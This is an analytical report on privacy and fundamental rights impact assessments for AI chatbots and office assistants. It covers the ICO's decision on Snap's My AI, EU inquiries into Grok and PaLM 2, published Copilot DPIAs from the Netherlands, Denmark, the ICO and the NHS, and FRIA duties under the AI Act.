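In each of the first four DPIAs, Snap rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high". It also rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "high", and marked it "accepted". Going by those documents, Article 36 required Snap to consult the ICO before launching My AI, but Snap had not done so. The ICO therefore alleged a second breach in its preliminary notice.

Snap answered that the entry was a mistake made in the first DPIA and carried unnoticed into the next three versions. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that staff had met between 22 and 24 February 2023 and concluded that the remaining risk was medium.

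The ICO noted inconsistencies in what Snap had told it, and that a process Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous" had repeated an important error four times. It still accepted Snap's explanation and found no breach of Article 36. The fifth DPIA records no high residual risks, so it did not trigger the Article 36 duty to consult the ICO either.

The mistake is plausible, since wrong entries easily survive when an old document is updated. But Snap gave this explanation while under investigation, after the ICO had threatened to stop the product, and the ICO cited no notes from the February meetings to support it. The ICO's legal reading is also generous to Snap. Article 36 applies where a DPIA "indicates" a high risk, and these four did, but the ICO looked at what Snap had actually concluded. It saw the "high" rating only because it had asked for the DPIA, three months after the launch.

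### What the ICO left undecided

The ICO found that Snap had a compliant DPIA as of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after My AI began processing users' data, although a DPIA must be done before processing begins. The ICO never made a final finding on whether the first four versions of the DPIA broke the law. It treated the fifth as replacing them, so it had no reason to order Snap to produce a better one.

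The ICO also did not decide whether My AI itself was lawful. It did not assess whether Snap's legal grounds were valid, whether keeping conversations for the life of an account was acceptable, or whether users expected their messages to produce advertisements. A DPIA can satisfy Article 35 by identifying the controller's legal grounds, even if a court would later reject them. Another company could therefore copy the structure of Snap's fifth DPIA, but could not cite the ICO's decision as approval for a similar chatbot.

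The Irish regulator was stricter in June 2025, when it found that the Department of Social Protection had left required details out of its DPIA for the facial matching it used to register people for a public services card. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the DPIA fell short on necessity, proportionality and risks. The regulator also found that the department had no valid legal basis for the facial matching. It fined the department a total of 550,000 euros for all the breaches and ordered it to stop the matching within nine months unless it found a legal basis. The department has appealed. Unlike My AI, this system had a narrow task that the department knew in advance, so a clear use does not guarantee a good DPIA.

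### Cases about a missing assessment

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority under the GDPR for Google, X and many other technology companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. On 12 September 2024 it opened an inquiry into PaLM 2, a Google language model (Data Protection Commission, 2024). It is examining whether Google had to carry out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop the model, and whether it did.

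This case could settle more than Snap's did, because it concerns the development of a general-purpose model and centers on the DPIA. A decision could establish when a developer has to assess training and what the assessment must contain. But none of the Irish regulator's ten final decisions in 2025 concerned PaLM 2. No decision seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than two years after the inquiry began, and Google has since replaced the model.

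Two Irish inquiries concern Grok, the AI model that powers a chatbot on the social network X. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) began to examine X's use of public posts to train Grok. It named lawfulness and transparency as issues and added purpose limitation in its annual report, but neither document mentions a DPIA. The regulator was still gathering information at the end of 2025.

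The later inquiry explicitly covers the assessment. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the inquiry on 17 February 2026, after media reports that people could ask Grok's account on X to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. The regulator is investigating whether X complied with Article 35, the GDPR's general principles, and its rules on legal grounds and data protection by design. It does not seem to have reached a decision yet.

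The danger was not hard to foresee in this case, even though the model was open-ended. "Nudify" apps that undress people in photographs were already notorious, and a tester with a few photographs of consenting adults could have found out in an afternoon whether Grok would do the same. Most of the people at risk were not the ones typing the requests, so a DPIA that covered only X's users would have missed them.

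Italy's regulator has taken some of the best-known action against chatbots, but not over a missing DPIA. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, citing inaccurate answers and a lack of information for users, legal basis for training and age checks. It later fined OpenAI over the legal basis, transparency, age checks and an unreported data breach. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

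### Regulators who look before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission also reviews products that companies show it voluntarily, outside its formal inquiries. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" in which the regulator can influence a product's design before any processing starts. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference that AI now makes up a quarter of the regulator's contacts with controllers, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

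Some of the resulting changes are small. The online marketplace Etsy added a help link and stated its retention periods after the Data Protection Commission (DPC) raised concerns about its chatbot, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. A more significant change involves several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their AI agents could reach. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that they have now promised not to. The regulator was particularly concerned about people who write to someone with such an agent without knowing that it can read their messages.

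The commitments on private messages protect people before the training happens, which the ICO's investigation of My AI could not do. But outsiders learn only what the regulator chooses to announce. The statement does not mention DPIAs, so other organisations cannot tell whether the companies had identified the problem in their own assessments or the regulator had to point it out.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

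A different EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to society. These include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, gender-based violence and damage to people's health. Companies must do this every year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

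A DSA assessment requires a platform to consider how its service could affect people, whatever the purpose of the processing. This avoids the difficulty that a broad purpose causes for the necessity test in a DPIA. The platform must also send its results to the Commission, whereas a controller can normally keep a DPIA to itself.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's features on X. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission suspects X, among other breaches, of failing to carry out a special risk assessment and submit it before deploying the features. A senior official told reporters that the Commission believed X had not made one. The Commission is also examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal and sexually explicit images. PPC Land's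 *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the articles of the Act at issue as 34, on assessing risks, 35, on reducing them, and 42, on reporting.

X has used Grok on its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one of them, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that users later used Grok to generate and share at least 23,000 such images.

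Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and argues that X should have assessed Grok, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. She writes that platforms' reports will be of little use if platforms can decide for themselves which features count as part of the service. X could dispute that reading, and the case was still open when she wrote on 3 December. The council would have a similar problem if its supplier added a feature and nobody treated it as part of the processing already assessed.

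The Commission has recently challenged the quality of other platforms' assessments, though neither case is about a chatbot. In November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its video feed can lead people into a run of harmful content (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram was, and had overlooked tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos of public figures (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

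Both companies can still reply, and the Commission may change its mind. The Commission is testing the assessments against evidence of what happened on the platforms, whereas the ICO declined to judge several of Snap's conclusions. The Commission had millions of scam advertisements to compare with Meta's ratings. Regulators have less evidence to compare with a DPIA for a new product, unless they review it again after people have used the product for a while.

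The Commission has now also designated ChatGPT under the DSA, along with Reddit and Roblox, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. It did so around the end of August 2026. The risk assessment duties start four months after a service is notified, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT should be due around the new year.

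## What have published assessments of workplace assistants found?

The ICO saw Snap's DPIAs only after My AI had launched. Dutch public bodies, by contrast, try to assess office software jointly before most of their staff use it, and they publish the results. Their assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, is probably the most thorough public DPIA of a general assistant so far.

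These are umbrella DPIAs, in which one body assesses a product on behalf of many organisations, and each organisation then completes the assessment for its own uses. This divides the council's problem between specialists, who have the time and negotiating power to study the product, and the organisation itself, which knows its own files and staff and can study the uses.

### How the Dutch examined Copilot

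SLM Rijk and the education cooperative SURF both hired the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Microsoft 365 Copilot, and both published their first DPIAs of it in December 2024. SLM Rijk, an office at the Ministry of Justice and Security, manages the Dutch central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Its DPIA covered the paid business licence, and SURF's covered the paid education licence. SURF looked only at staff and adult students, because Microsoft does not sell that licence for minors, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

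The paid licence connects Copilot to an organisation's own documents, mailboxes, calendars and chats, so the assessors had to study two kinds of data. Content data are users' prompts, the material Copilot retrieves and its answers. Diagnostic data are the software's records of its own use, such as who opened which feature and when it crashed.

Privacy Company tested Copilot as well as using Microsoft's documents. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the consultants ran Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser for the 217-page update of September 2025, and intercepted its network traffic. They found 208 types of telemetry event. They also examined what Microsoft provides when people request their own data under the GDPR, and checked Copilot's answers to their questions. Few individual customers would have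 the skills or time for these tests.

### Four high risks in December 2024

The government's DPIA found four high and six low risks. SURF's ran to 213 pages and found the same number of high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, as the Dutch trade site Computable reported. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025) lists the four high risks:

- People who asked to see the service data that Microsoft held about them did not get a clear answer.
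- Organisations lost control over personal data because Microsoft did not explain what it collected.
- Someone might re-identify people from pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, because Microsoft had not disclosed how long it kept them.
- People might suffer economic or social harm if staff used generated text that contained wrong personal data about them.

All but the last concern what Microsoft calls "required service data", the minimum it says it needs to run the product. This includes account identifiers, device settings, the features a person uses and error reports. Microsoft is supposed to act as a processor, on the Dutch government's instructions. PONT Data&Privacy concludes from the DPIA that Microsoft was processing some data outside those instructions.

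The risks from logging service data depend little on what staff ask. A planner shortening a committee report and a social worker summarising a family's case notes produce much the same kind of service data, so the assessors could rate the logging without a list of uses. When Microsoft did not supply the facts the assessors needed, they rated the risk as high. That is a sensible way to treat missing information, and stricter than most controllers would choose for a product they had already decided to buy.

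The remaining risk, that answers contain wrong personal data, does depend on use. The assessors knew that Copilot made such errors but could not know which answers an organisation would act on. *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025), in the Rotterdam university's Erasmus Magazine, reported SURF's concern that users would place too much trust in false output. It also quoted a Microsoft blog post that described Copilot as sometimes "usefully wrong". The magazine expected particular problems if institutions used AI for admissions or job applications, and suggested that they might have to exclude certain departments.

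SLM Rijk explained the result to government IT managers in a three-page memo, *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024). SLM Rijk had repeatedly asked Microsoft for measures to reduce the risks and had suggested some itself, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SLM Rijk therefore advised that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. It had also begun a wider assessment of fundamental rights but suspended it because the method did not suit a general-purpose system.

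The memo allowed existing pilots to continue if they were "manageable". An organisation could meet that condition by, for example:

- not putting Copilot into full production;
- avoiding uses that the AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk;
- organising enough internal supervision;
- choosing no use that was aimed at processing personal data.

These limits protect people during a pilot, but the pilot then produces little evidence about the uses that could hurt someone. An organisation that follows the limits closely will still not know how Copilot performs on a personnel file.

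Municipalities received similar advice from the IBD, their joint information security service. Its *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025) emphasised that customer organisations do not always restrict access to the documents they keep in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, and that Copilot can then draw on them. Amsterdam decided not to start a planned pilot.

### What Microsoft changed

In early 2025, Microsoft promised SLM Rijk that by 4 April it would provide a reading guide for people who receive their data after an access request, and more detail on the types of service data, their purposes and how long it typically keeps them. Microsoft then announced that it had addressed all the concerns before the deadline and was confident that the assessors could revise their "high" ratings.

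Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported two medium and nine low risks. SURF's first DPIA also reported eleven risks, four high and seven low. Evidently the seven low risks stayed low, while two of the high risks were reduced to medium and two to low.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear answers to access requests | Promised a reading guide; explained that empty fields meant it had collected nothing | Low |
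| Loss of control over service data | Published more documentation on the data and their purposes | Low |
| Re-identification, with unknown retention | Disclosed a retention period of up to 18 months | Medium |
| Harm from wrong personal data in answers | Added a filter; promised changes to the interface | Medium |

In 2024 the assessors objected that they did not know how long Microsoft kept the data. By 2025 they knew the period was 18 months and thought it was too long. Microsoft replied that it may need the data for the full period, for purposes it had agreed with customers. A customer can shorten the period only by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365. PPC Land reports this as a theoretical option, and it would be impractical for a council to delete a social worker's account every few months to clear the logs.

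To address wrong personal data, Microsoft promised to add "friction" to the interface, meaning design changes that prompt people to check an answer before they use it. The details were confidential and Microsoft had not yet introduced the changes, so Privacy Company could not test whether they worked. In one of the odd failures from Privacy Company's own tests, Copilot answered a question about international data transfers by suggesting five recent scientific papers with different titles, all with a reference to the same article in the test organisation's SharePoint. A user who checked only that the reference led to a real document would have missed the error. Examples like this show that such errors occur, but not how often an organisation should expect them with its own documents.

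Microsoft's new Workplace Harms filter raised a different difficulty. It is meant to stop Copilot from evaluating employees based on their workplace communications. Microsoft says it developed the filter in dialogue with works councils, which represent employees. The filter guards against some of the worst uses, such as a manager asking which members of a team seem unmotivated.

But when Privacy Company wrote its update, Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not adjust it or turn it off. The assessors wanted more information about this filter and the one for harmful content, and more control over both, because filtering can leave a summary incomplete without the reader noticing. The council faced the same risk when a supplier's filter removed descriptions of abuse from a child protection summary. The consultants could tell that a filter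 existed, but not what it would remove from a particular file.

### What passed to the user organisations

SURF stopped advising institutions against using Copilot and instead recommended caution, asking them to weigh the risks for each type of use. Most of the nine "low" ratings apply only if the institution takes the measures that the DPIA recommends.

The measures include:

- deciding which work and learning tasks staff and students may use Copilot for;
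- writing clear rules on generative AI;
- choosing the privacy-friendly settings, including blocking access to Microsoft's Bing search engine;
- monitoring the quality of work produced with Copilot;
- sending SURF copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data or wrongly filtered answers.

An administrator can block Bing in a few minutes, but deciding which tasks are acceptable is the hardest part of the DPIA, and the umbrella assessment leaves that to the organisation. This is reasonable because SURF does not know which university uses Copilot to prepare for meetings and which wants to try it on admissions. Still, the Dutch assessors rated the risk high and advised against using Copilot when they lacked information about Microsoft's logging, whereas they made organisations responsible for assessing the uses they did not know about.

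The complaints procedure will probably miss many errors. People can only complain about a false statement if they know about it, and most of the people Copilot writes about are not using it. If a tutor's Copilot summary confuses a student with someone of the same name, the student will have no reason to complain until the mistake affects a decision, and even then may not learn that Copilot was involved. Staff may also correct errors without reporting them. SURF can use complaints to identify types of failure, but few complaints would not mean that errors are rare.

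Privacy Company said it would reassess Copilot after six months and warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little. The result came somewhat later than that. In a post updated on 27 May 2026, Microsoft reported that SLM Rijk and SURF had not changed their advice. Microsoft presents this as confirmation that responsible use "continues to be possible", and it is, but the accuracy of Copilot's answers and the 18-month retention were both still rated medium risks. On accuracy, Microsoft says that Copilot supports users and does not make decisions for them, so users must review what it writes and organisations must make sure users understand this.

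The post also calls Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands that has undergone a full DPIA. Whether that is right depends on what counts as "full", because SURF had already published a DPIA of its own assistant, EduGenAI, in September 2025.

### Several organisations, one assessment

The University of Twente announced a Copilot pilot for 250 staff in September 2026. Its chief information security officer, Henk Swaters, said a thorough assessment already existed, and argued that it was better to provide AI safely than to hold it back, since many staff were already using it (Kuipers (2026), in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*). SURF still saw some privacy risks at the time. The university approved the pilot before knowing how staff would use the tool, which it hopes to learn by the end of the year.

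By contrast, the IT director of Hogeschool Rotterdam, a university of applied sciences, told the student magazine that the institution had restricted Copilot because changes in the product's terms and capabilities meant the institution could no longer vouch for safe and responsible use (van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*). It is preparing to switch to EduGenAI.

In its temporary pilot of Copilot Chat, the Dutch benefits agency UWV limits staff to non-sensitive tasks unrelated to case files, such as preparing for meetings or making presentations from public sources. *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the responsible minister told parliament the agency processes no personal data in the pilot. That must refer to the content of the work, since a product with individual log-ins inevitably handles some data about the staff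 who use it. Because the pilot excludes case files, the agency's evaluation at the end of the year should show whether staff find Copilot Chat useful, but not whether it can summarise a disability claim correctly.

These institutions, whether cautious or eager, could all defend their decisions under the Dutch advice, because it gives them a great deal of information about the product but leaves the choice of uses to them.

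### A Danish assessment that names the uses

Denmark's state authorities have an umbrella DPIA that goes further in assessing uses. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is by Økonomistyrelsen, which runs the state's purchasing programme, and Statens It, which runs the state's IT and serves about 42,000 users, mostly in 24 ministerial areas. The two agencies produced a first version on 1 December 2025 and a second, of 245 pages, on 23 February 2026.

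The Danish agencies limit their analysis to three uses of Copilot:

- **Internal work:** drafting tender documents, summarising a report or preparing speaking notes, but not handling citizens' cases or personnel cases.
- **Internal support chat:** answering employees' general questions about, for example, holiday rules or how to enter an expense in the accounts.
- **Casework about citizens:** drafting letters and decisions for a member of staff, without letting citizens use Copilot themselves.

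The analysis may not serve as a basis for any other use. It specifically excludes profiling, public chatbots, and fully automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR.

These categories work fairly well for the council's first morning. The planner's committee report counts as internal work and the social worker's summary as casework. The personnel officer's request to pick the strongest applicants fits none of the three, and ranking people would probably also count as profiling. But the casework category is very wide. It could cover both a letter confirming a change of address and a draft refusal of a residence permit, and a wrong sentence would matter far more in the refusal.

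Because the agencies named the uses, they could identify risks that arise from them. Their list of 11 includes wrong answers that lead to wrong decisions, unjustified discrimination, staff approving drafts without meaningful review, and decisions that are automated in practice although a person signs them. It also includes "scope creep", where employees who are unsure what Copilot is for start using it for other things. The risk table in Microsoft's ready-made DPIA for public bodies has no row for any of these risks.

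The agencies conclude that effective safeguards can reduce the overall risk to low to medium, and that authorities therefore do not have to consult the Danish regulator for these three uses. That conclusion depends heavily on what each authority does. The data protection officer who commented on the analysis highlighted its dependence on organisational measures and the risk of decisions being automated in practice. Each authority has to supplement the analysis with its own plans and consult its own data protection officer. The central rating does not apply to an authority whose caseworkers have too little time to check drafts.

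### The ICO's draft for itself

The ICO, which examined My AI, has also assessed an assistant for its own staff. Yacomine's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, an undated internal draft marked version 0.1, covers a Copilot pilot with about 30 users. The plan was to start with one business area, such as the communications team, and revise the DPIA before any wider rollout.

The draft lists specific uses for Copilot, including summarising meetings and long email chains, writing first drafts of articles and media briefings, checking text against the ICO's style guide, and finding trends in spreadsheets. The list of personal data is much broader. Copilot can draw on documents, emails, calendars, chats and meetings about employees, members of the public and everyone else whose data the ICO handles in its routine work, probably including special category and criminal offence data. Writing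 a media briefing requires very little of this data. The difference arises because Copilot's access depends on the user's file permissions, not the task. The ICO planned to correct labels and permissions as it moved its files to SharePoint Online.

The section on necessity is weak, and the ICO would probably question it if a developer submitted it. It states that Copilot processes only the data necessary to provide its services, and describes the purpose as "enhancing user experience and improving the service", which is a supplier's purpose. The ICO's own reason, to free staff for more valuable work, appears a few paragraphs later, but the section does not compare Copilot with a less intrusive tool, such as an assistant that sees only the document a user has open.

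The ICO's assessment is an early draft with no approver, release date or review date filled in. It does give specific retention periods where the ICO controls the settings. The ICO would keep prompts and answers for 7 days (the same as its Teams chats), audit data for 90 days and usage reports for 30 days. But a customer can set retention periods only for data under its own control, and Microsoft's 18-month policy for diagnostic data applies to Microsoft 365 in general.

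The consultation section of the ICO's draft assessment of its Copilot pilot lists an internal forum of specialists in security, information management and IT, but no members of the public. The ICO judged that its existing privacy notice covered the pilot. A person who had complained to the ICO about an employer would therefore have received no new information about Copilot.

### Templates in the NHS and a product still in development

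NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* gives health and care organisations a text to adapt locally. It advises them to review different uses separately, because the risk can vary with the intended use. This is a looser form of the umbrella model, since each organisation writes its own version.

A separate *Data Protection Impact Assessment* covers Copilot Chat, which Microsoft rolled out to all users of NHS.net Connect, the health service's shared email and collaboration platform. Copilot Chat cannot search an organisation's files on its own, so it avoids the problem of old permissions. But staff can still give it patient data by pasting text, uploading a file, or letting it read the page they have open in Microsoft's Edge browser, which may be an intranet page. Whether they do depends on training and habits.

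Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) describes an assessment of SURF's own assistant, done before the product existed. EduGenAI will offer open models on SURF's servers and, if an institution allows it, commercial models in the cloud. The consultants could not test the accuracy of its answers or its effects on human rights, but they mapped the data flows and turned the risks they found into development goals. These include removing IP addresses and other identifiers from queries, masking personal data before a query is sent to an outside model, and storing the chat history on the user's own device.

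The DPIA lists 12 risks and rates them all as low, provided that SURF meets every goal and institutions help to test the measures. At that stage, the ratings were targets for the design rather than findings about a working product. SURF could influence the design far more than Microsoft's customers can. For example, it could set a short default retention period, whereas the Copilot assessors had to negotiate over retention. SURF expects to scale the service up for production from January 2027.

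| Assessment | Scope | Stated uses | Were outputs tested? | Risks | Decision and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch government and SURF, Copilot | Paid versions with access to files | General office help; each organisation decides on tasks | Yes, with sample questions | 4 high in 2024; 2 medium and 9 low in 2025 | Not yet, then limited use; same advice in May 2026 |
| Danish state, Copilot | State authorities | Three named uses, with exclusions | No test results in the summary | 11, low to medium overall after safeguards | Lawful for the three uses; updates as needed |
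| ICO draft, Copilot | Pilot with about 30 users | Meeting notes, drafts, spreadsheets, email | Only a check that the tool worked | Include files with wrong permissions | Unsigned draft; revision before wider use |
| NHS England template, Copilot | Health and care organisations | Day-to-day tasks, adapted locally | Depends on each organisation | Vary with the use | Each organisation decides |
| SURF, EduGenAI | Assistant still in development | Education and research | Not yet possible | 12, low if SURF meets its goals | Testing with institutions, then production |

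### What the assessors could and could not check

The assessments were strongest on things that stay the same whatever a user types. The assessors read contracts, traced data to servers, compared Microsoft's documentation with its network traffic, and recommended settings. Their findings were specific enough for Microsoft to respond to, and outsiders can see which problems it fixed.

The assessments had much less evidence about risks to the people described in the assistants' answers. Privacy Company's sample questions exposed invented sources, and the Danish agencies thought carefully about how caseworkers might misuse a draft. Neither approach shows how many caseworkers will fail to check a draft, or how often an error will concern someone's income, health or immigration status. That evidence would have to come from inside an organisation using the assistant.

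The pilots could supply some of the evidence, but most of them exclude the uses that matter for data protection. UWV keeps personal data out of its pilot, and the ICO planned to start with a team such as communications, whose press releases mention few private individuals, rather than with the staff who investigate complaints.

### Bargaining power and the cost of keeping up

Microsoft answered SLM Rijk and SURF with a list of dated commitments that a single council could not have obtained. It says the resulting changes benefit all its commercial customers. A school in Portugal, for example, can now read documentation that Dutch negotiators asked for. Suppliers outside the AI business also respond to DPIAs. In July 2026, Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported that AFAS was changing its personnel and payroll software after a SURF DPIA found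 14 high risks in it.

SURF found more to object to in the payroll system, which has a known purpose, than in Copilot, which had four high risks. This may be partly because the payroll system's uses were easier to examine. The number of risks in a DPIA is a poor guide to which product is more dangerous.

Sharing the work should also save money. The ICO's draft covers about 30 users and is 169 pages long. The Danish analysis is not much longer and can serve tens of thousands of people, although each authority still has to add its own part. Some duplication between countries is unavoidable because the legal grounds for using AI in public authorities, on which the Danish agencies spend roughly 36 pages, depend partly on national law. But Copilot's network traffic and retention periods should be much the same in Denmark and the Netherlands, so countries have little reason to each investigate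 them from scratch.

The harder part is repeating an assessment as the product changes. Microsoft (2026) lists new Copilot features in release notes of more than 120,000 words, and the entry for 4 November 2026 covers only one week's changes. At that pace, Microsoft would have released about 37 batches of changes between SURF's update in September 2025 and the report of the next reassessment in May 2026. Many of the changes are trivial, such as a new button in Excel, but someone has to read the notes to find out which are not. Microsoft also releases features to some users in an organisation before others, so two colleagues may have slightly different products on the same day.

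The Danish agencies list changes to Copilot's terms and functions among their 11 risks and plan to audit Microsoft's processes continually. They needed a second version of their analysis after 12 weeks. In the Netherlands, SLM Rijk and SURF have not changed their advice on Copilot since September 2025, but Hogeschool Rotterdam decided for itself that the product had changed too much.

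## Do fundamental rights assessments and developers' duties under the AI Act fill the gap?

The Danish agencies could assess what Copilot might do to people because they limited themselves to three named uses. The EU's AI Act also starts from uses, requiring some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use certain high-risk AI systems. It separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess those models for large-scale dangers. The Act does not apply to a British council serving British residents, so the council has only its DPIA and cannot rely on these two duties to cover what the DPIA misses.

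### Who must assess, and what

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) when they use a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III. The annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, and critical infrastructure, which Article 27 exempts. Banks and insurers must also carry out a FRIA if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A supermarket that ranks job applicants with AI has no such duty, although a council using the same high-risk system would.

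According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, a web copy of the provision, the assessment must describe:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

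The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. It must update its own assessment when something changes.

This list omits two important parts of a DPIA. Article 27 does not require the deployer to assess whether it needs the system or whether the benefits justify the effects on people. It also has no counterpart to prior consultation. The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products, but does not need the authority's approval. Article 27 would therefore not stop a council that reported a serious risk of unfair rankings from starting to rank the next day.

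Notification is still an improvement in one respect, because AI authorities will receive every FRIA without having to ask. The ICO found the "high" rating in Snap's DPIAs only after it had demanded the documents.

### What changed in 2026

Under the original Article 27, if a DPIA already met one of the article's obligations, the FRIA had to "complement" it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, replaced this wording, and a deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This saves some writing, but the deployer must still carry out the FRIA, with the same six required contents.

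The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, must write a questionnaire for the FRIA with room for these cross-references. The Commission published a draft with an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. It also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, whereas the EDPB's DPIA template is optional.

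The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only Annex III systems, so it applies to the council from 2 December 2027.

A public body may have even longer. Systems already on the market on that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the recitals, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type went on sale. A council could therefore apparently buy a recruitment tool in 2028 that first went on sale in 2026, and have until 2030 to assess it. Tools built on language models change so often that few may qualify for the exemption, but the amendment does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a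 significant change.

### Why a general assistant usually falls outside

Annex III describes systems by what they are "intended" to do. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, 2026). A supplier that describes its assistant as a tool for writing, searching and summarising has therefore not placed a recruitment system on the market, even if the assistant can rank applicants.

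The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that the provider does not intend but could expect. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse, but its possibility does not make a system high-risk.

Because sales materials count, a supplier's advertising can change whether its system is high-risk. If the supplier's website promised that the assistant would "shortlist candidates in minutes", the system would probably be high-risk, and the council, as its deployer, would have to do a FRIA. The council should keep copies of the sales pages with the contract.

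A system can also be exempt from the high-risk rules even though its use is on the list. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a person's assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) fears that providers will use this exemption as a loophole. It wants the exemption to apply narrowly, and wants the Commission to monitor it and revise the rules if necessary.

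### Three uses of one assistant

Suppose the council is in the EU and it is early 2028, so the high-risk rules apply. The council's staff want to use the same assistant for three tasks.

| | Drafting letters | Summarising complaints | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the high-risk list? | No | Usually not | Yes |
| DPIA | Yes, within the general assessment | Yes, preferably as a separate use | Yes, as a separate use |
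| FRIA | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Council's role under the AI Act | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, and also provider if the supplier did not intend this use |

**Drafting letters.** The AI Act adds very little to the DPIA here. The council must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since July the Act has stated that it need not guarantee any particular level. The council does not need a FRIA to use the assistant to draft a letter telling a family that it is losing its housing support, as long as the assistant only words a decision that a person has made.

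**Summarising complaints.** An officer's use of AI to summarise forty tenants' letters on one page is also outside the high-risk list. The list covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Summarising a case for an officer who is about to decide a benefits appeal comes close to that use. The provider could argue that the summary only prepares for the officer's own assessment, and rely on the exemption.

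The social worker's summary of a family's case notes probably does not need a FRIA either. The list includes systems that help judges to research and interpret facts, but a social worker who prepares a report for a court is not acting on the judge's behalf. Yet a sentence missing from this summary could do more harm than one missing in any of the council's other examples.

**Ranking applicants.** Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and scoring people from their applications is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. The supplier never intended the assistant for this, and under Article 25(1) an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) notes that a deployer can also take on a provider's duties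 by selling or using a system under its own brand, or by substantially modifying it.

If the personnel department adopted the assistant to rank applicants, the council would have to meet the Act's requirements for a software maker. It would need a risk management system, technical documentation, evidence of accuracy, a quality management system, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU's database. As a deployer, it would also have to tell applicants about the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and carry out the FRIA.

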